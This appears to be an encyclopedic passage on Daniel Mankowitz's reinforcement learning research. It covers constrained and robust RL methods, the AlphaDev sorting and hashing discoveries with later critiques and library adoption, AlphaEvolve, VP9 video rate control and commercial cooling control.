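An agent that was robust only in its return overshot the cost limit almost as much as the ordinary agent, so robustness in return doesn't carry over to staying within the limit. The gain in return from R3C is smaller than the reported spread of 78 to 93 points, so the drop in overshoot is the more convincing result. Even so, an average overshoot of 0.10 is about as large as the limits in the tasks the paper describes in detail, which were 0.1 or 0.115. In one walker task, R3C instead kept costs far below the limit, which the team took as a sign of excessive caution.

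Sometimes no policy can meet the limit, perhaps because a product manager guessed the figure. In *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) treated such limits as soft, meaning undesirable but not catastrophic to break. Their algorithm learns how fast λ should change. It updates λ, the critic and the actor on one part of the data, measures the critic's error on another part, and adjusts λ's step size to reduce that error. They report a better balance of return and violations than the alternatives on four simulated tasks. The critic's error measures that balance only indirectly, and they chose it because it worked best of the measures they tried.

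### Objections

A limit on expected cost permits individual violations. If the cost in the earlier example is the chance of a crash, policy A crashes half the time, yet an agent that uses it on a quarter of its attempts still meets the limit. A robot with a 25% limit on average torque can still run a motor at full force for a moment. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommended counting the violations of each limit separately and checking whether rare disasters become rarer, which would reveal the problem but not prevent it. A designer can also set a very low limit on the chance of a crash, but the 1% limit in the rover test still allows one crash in a hundred attempts.

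Agents trained with RCPO may break the limit during training. In the robot tests, λ started at zero, so the agents at first learned as if there were no limit. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed RCPO among the methods that violate limits during training and respect them only afterwards. Such violations do no harm in a simulator, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also listed learning on the real system as a challenge. For that they pointed to safety layers, additions to the network that had let agents learn a task without any violations. Tessler and colleagues noted that one such method has the drawback of needing prior knowledge of the system.

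Robust methods also require someone to choose the uncertainty set, and the choice affects performance. Mankowitz and colleagues found that the robust pendulum agent did better when they made one of its training pendulums more like the test pendulums. On the cart, replacing the longest training pole with one of 3.5 metres made the agent worse, probably because its training then covered a system it would never encounter. They defended choosing the set by hand as common practice, since engineers often know how their machines vary. In the version of the paper published in 2020, they also learned the altered models from recorded data. This worked better than the hand-picked set in some cases, but the learned models still miss any fault that isn't in the data.

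Researchers were still working on how to choose the set in November 2026. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, studied uncertainty about the reward, where the set contains different rewards that the designer might have meant. They pointed out that many of these rewards lead to the same behaviour, so a search for the worst case wastes effort moving between them. For example, if two actions lead to the same place, rewards of 0.2 and 0.5 make the same action better by the same margin as rewards of 0.6 and 0.9. Liu and colleagues kept one reward from each group that leads to the same behaviour, and reported higher returns and smaller losses when the reward changed. Their method makes better use of a given set, but the designer still has to supply the reward at its centre and decide how far the set extends. It also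 doesn't deal with changes in the machine itself, which Mankowitz studied.

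## Results from working systems: AlphaDev, video compression and building cooling

AlphaDev, the project Mankowitz is best known for, largely avoids the mismatch between simulator and machine because it produces short computer programs that researchers can simply run. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how AlphaDev builds these programs one processor instruction at a time.

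The paper has 30 authors. Mankowitz is the corresponding author and the first of seven equal contributors. According to the paper's contribution statement, he, Andrea Michi and Anton Zhernov conceived the idea and led the research.

Mankowitz said in The Naked Scientists' *AI writes code that runs 70% faster than ours* that chips were approaching their physical limits while demand for energy kept rising, so the team looked for savings in basic routines that computers run trillions of times a day. The experiments measured running time but not energy use.

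### Why routines for three to five items matter

Programs usually sort a long list by splitting it. Quicksort, for example, picks one value, puts smaller items on one side and larger ones on the other, and then does the same to each side. Once the pieces are very short, a special routine can sort them. One long sort may call such routines thousands of times.

The best human-written routines for very short lists are sorting networks, which carry out the same series of compare-and-swap steps whatever the data. Three steps are enough to sort three numbers. The fixed order matters because a processor starts work on upcoming instructions early. When a program contains an "if", the processor must predict which way it will go, and a wrong prediction wastes that work. A network can avoid this if it is written as branchless code, using conditional moves that copy a value only if the last comparison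 came out a certain way.

### Writing a program as a game

The team turned programming into a single-player game, with the parts of an ordinary RL task:

- The state is the program so far, plus the contents of memory and the registers after running it on test inputs. Registers are the few slots where a processor keeps the values it is working on.
- An action adds one instruction, such as copying a value, comparing two values, making a conditional move or jumping to another part of the program.
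- The reward depends on how correctly the program sorts the test inputs, and on either its length or its measured running time.

A few rules shrink the search, such as allowing AlphaDev to read and write each memory location only once and forbidding two comparisons in a row. Correctness is easy to check for short lists, since three numbers can fall into only 13 orders, counting ties. Six numbers can fall into 4,683 orders, and the team found that this growth was the main obstacle to longer routines.

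AlphaDev's search method comes from AlphaZero. Before AlphaDev chooses each instruction, a neural network suggests promising options and predicts how well the finished program will do. The search then tries many continuations, focusing on those that look best, and tends to choose the instruction it explored most often. Afterwards the network learns to imitate the search's choices, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

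The network also learned to predict running time, so the team had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. For the final comparison, they used 100 machines and took the fifth percentile of the timings, because interference from other work usually makes a program look slower. Training took two days at most.

### The swap move

AlphaDev's best-known discovery removes one instruction from the sorting network for three numbers, A, B and C. The first step orders B and C so that B ≤ C. The second compares A with C, puts the larger last and keeps the smaller, S. The third compares S with B and puts the smaller first and the larger in the middle.

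At that point the register for first place still holds A. The standard routine copies S into it, then replaces S with B if B should come first. AlphaDev leaves out the copy, which is safe in both possible cases:

- If S is less than B, then S must be A, because C is never less than B. The register already holds the right number.
- Otherwise B belongs in first place, and it overwrites whatever was there.

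For the inputs 9, 2 and 8, S is 8 and the register still holds 9. The 2 then replaces the 9, and the result is 2, 8, 9. The standard routine calculates min(A, B, C) where min(A, B) is enough, and using the simpler calculation cuts the routine from 18 instructions to 17. A similar trick, the copy move, saves an instruction when sorting eight numbers.

### Program length and speed

The table compares AlphaDev's programs with the human benchmarks. A "variable" routine accepts any list up to the stated length. VarInt decodes numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data.

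| Routine | AlphaDev's instructions | Human benchmark's instructions | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 17 | 18 | – |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | – |
| Sort 5 | 42 | 46 | – |
| Variable sort 3 | 21 | 33 | 3.9% |
| Variable sort 4 | 37 | 66 | 5.3% |
| Variable sort 5 | 63 | 115 | 5.8% |
| VarInt | 27 | 31 | 67% |

The lengths and times come from separate training runs, one rewarding short programs and the other fast ones. The distinction matters for programs with branches, such as variable sort 5, where longer correct programs tended to run faster. On a competitive programming problem, AlphaDev's program had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human solution, but took about 12% less time because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

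AlphaDev's variable sort for up to four items also differs from the human version, which checks the length and calls a separate network for each case. AlphaDev's program sorts the first three items and, if there is a fourth, uses a simplified routine to put it in place.

The team also tested whether RL was necessary. They compared AlphaDev with a method that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps the improvements, and gave that method at least as much computing time. It failed to find a correct sorting program when it started from nothing. When it started from a near-optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on the three fixed-length sorts and used less computation. AlphaDev still did better on the variable-length sorts, so the case for RL is stronger there.

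### Why the gain is 70% on some lists and 1.7% on others

In *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) announced speed improvements of up to 70% for short sequences and about 1.7% for those above 250,000 items. The baseline was the existing code in libc++, the C++ library of the LLVM compiler project. In the paper's supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues break the figures down by processor and type of number, using a minus sign to show less time.

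| Items in list | Intel Skylake, integers | ARMv8, integers | AMD Zen 2, integers | Intel Skylake, decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −70.9% | −61.0% | −69.7% | −71.1% |
| 16 | −9.1% | −4.6% | −2.7% | +2.1% |
| 1,024 | −2.8% | −2.6% | −0.7% | +0.5% |
| 262,144 | −1.0% | −1.7% | No clear change | +1.2% |

The new routine can sort a five-item list by itself. When a list has 262,144 items, most of the time is spent splitting it, a step AlphaDev did not change, so the speed gain almost disappears. Sorting long lists of decimals became slightly slower on the Intel chip.

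Most of the gain on very short lists probably comes from removing the branches that "if" statements created in the old library routines, rather than from the swap move. The new routine for four items cut running time by 57% to 75% without using the swap move. It is a standard sorting network of five compare-and-swap steps, which human programmers already knew how to write. AlphaDev found it independently, and the team got it into the library.

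### Into the C++ library

The code went into use more than a year before the paper appeared in June 2023. On 24 January 2022 Gelmi (2022), in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, proposed adding it to libc++, and Klauser committed the change on 8 April.

The team first translated AlphaDev's instructions back into C++ so that the library could use them on different processors. To sort five items, they chose a 43-instruction program over the 42-instruction one because it produced more efficient C++. According to the paper, the new code was the first change to these routines in over a decade.

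In *Modify std::sort*, nilayvaish (2022) proposed a different change to the same sort function in March 2022. It used a method called BlockQuickSort to improve the splitting step, and nilayvaish reported gains of up to 50% for numbers, compared with AlphaDev's 1.7%.

Klauser (2024) reorganised the sorting code in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* but kept AlphaDev's swap move. According to LLVM's change log, the maintainers withdrew this change in September 2024 because it seemed to slow down small sorts, then restored it in October because it sped up larger ones.

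Mankowitz and Michi also applied AlphaDev to hashing, which turns data into a number that a program can use to find the data quickly. They reported a 30% speed gain for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, and the new function went into Abseil, another open-source C++ library.

### Criticism and replies

Justine Tunney (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, explained the swap move in plain code and found the discovery real but small. The deleted line, she wrote, "looks like it's doing something, but it's actually doing nothing". She then put the new routines into her own quicksort, which sorted 255 megabytes a second with them and 275 when a simple insertion sort handled the short pieces instead. This was one program on one processor, so it doesn't contradict the libc++ results, but it shows that a program can get slower when one of its routines is replaced with a faster one.

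The speedup also depends on the data being sorted. Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) used AlphaDev's routines and reported a 1.5-fold speedup over classical quicksort on arrays of 10,000 items that were already in order. However, classical quicksort is easier to beat than a tuned library.

A more serious objection is that *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives programs of 14 and 15 instructions that sort three numbers, although the AlphaDev paper claims to have proved, by checking every possibility, that none shorter than 17 can. The 14-instruction program uses a loop. The 15-instruction one has no branches, but looks up each number's destination in a small table. Neri also wrote an ordinary C++ version, and in his tests AlphaDev's took 6% to 29% longer to run, depending on the compiler and processor.

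Ullrich and Hack (*Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, 2025) largely settled the dispute over length. They searched every program made only of copies, comparisons and conditional moves, and confirmed that the minimum is 17 instructions, including the six that load and store the numbers. Neri's programs are shorter because they use other instructions. The AlphaDev paper's claim therefore holds for what was presumably AlphaDev's instruction set, but not for the processor as a whole, and the paper didn't make that restriction clear.

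Ullrich and Hack's search used no learning, and it was also much faster:

| Items | Ullrich and Hack, on a notebook | AlphaDev, on Google's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.097 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 11 minutes | About 17.5 hours |

One study found and timed 5,602 programs of the shortest possible length for sorting three numbers. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds, while AlphaDev's took 6.7 and ranked 1,494th. The gap between the two narrowed to less than 4% when they were used inside a quicksort.

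The search times aren't entirely comparable. Ullrich and Hack built knowledge of sorting into their search, for example by discarding partial programs that had made too little progress towards a sorted list. AlphaDev also had some hand-written rules, but its method worked on VarInt and on routines with branches, which Ullrich and Hack did not attempt. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Armando Solar-Lezama valued this generality and AlphaDev's ability to learn from a reward "without needing any guidance from training examples".

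Instructions that handle several numbers at once can also make sorting faster. *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), published by mimicry, reports a 12-instruction routine of this kind that sorts four items 43% to 69% faster than AlphaDev's. In Ullrich and Hack's tests, mimicry's routine won by a smaller margin, taking 8.8 milliseconds to AlphaDev's 10.4, and had no advantage when used inside a quicksort.

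This later work shows that RL wasn't necessary for fixed lists of three to five items. AlphaDev's threefold speedup on VarInt is better evidence for the method, although it applies to decoding single values.

### From AlphaDev to AlphaEvolve

Mankowitz and Michi acknowledged that working with individual instructions gets harder as programs grow, and said they were exploring high-level languages such as C++. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025 after Mankowitz had left, works with high-level code but uses a different method. Gemini language models propose changes to an existing program, automatic tests score the results, and the better programs become the starting point for further changes.

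AlphaEvolve allowed DeepMind to work on much longer programs and more varied problems than AlphaDev had. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. It also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. AlphaDev started from an empty program and learned only from its reward, while AlphaEvolve draws on what language models have learned from human code. Both still need an automatic way to measure whether one program is better than another.

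### Compressing video

Mankowitz also co-authored *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, which Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues published in 2022. VP9 is a video format that YouTube uses. For each frame, the encoder picks a number that sets how much detail to discard. The whole video has to stay within a target size, so bits used on one frame are not available for later ones.

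This is a constrained problem like those in Mankowitz's simulation studies, but a single penalty for exceeding the target works poorly when some videos are much harder to compress than others. The team instead made the agent compete with its own past results on the same video and target. If either its current or past results exceeded the target, the agent won by exceeding it by less than before. Otherwise it won by producing better picture quality. A win earned a reward of 1 and a loss −1, so easy and hard videos counted equally.

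The agent used MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of what its actions will do. It made videos 6.28% smaller on average than the standard control method in the open-source VP9 encoder did at the same measured quality, and kept closer to the target size. DeepMind reported an average saving of 4% after launching it on part of YouTube's live traffic. The live figure is the better guide to its practical value because it covers a large and varied set of real videos.

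### Cooling commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2022, describes how Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, including Mankowitz, tested an agent at two real sites with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls. The agent adjusted the equipment that makes chilled water for air conditioning. A mistake could leave a building too warm or damage a machine, so the team couldn't let it learn by unrestricted trial and error. Instead, the agent first learned from records of how the existing controller had run each plant.

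The team handled safety limits by ruling out actions, whereas RCPO penalizes violations. Some limits apply directly to the settings, and a program can check those before the settings are used. Others apply to the results, such as the water temperature, so the agent had to predict the effect of each setting. It discarded settings it predicted would break a limit and chose among the rest according to predicted energy use. If a prediction was wrong, the agent could still choose a setting that broke a limit on the results.

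The agent saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other, compared with the existing controls. Because it controlled physical equipment, these are among Mankowitz's most direct results on the problem he had studied in simulation. Two sites are too few to show how much energy a typical building would save.

### The large team papers

Mankowitz also co-authored several papers with larger teams. They include the 2022 paper on AlphaCode, which wrote solutions to programming competition problems; a 2023 paper on magnetic control of the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor; Nash Learning from Human Feedback, on training language models from people's preferences between answers; and the first Gemini report, which has more than a thousand authors. An author list shows that he contributed to a project, but not what he did or how much. The AlphaDev paper also states who conceived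 the project, built the system and wrote the text.
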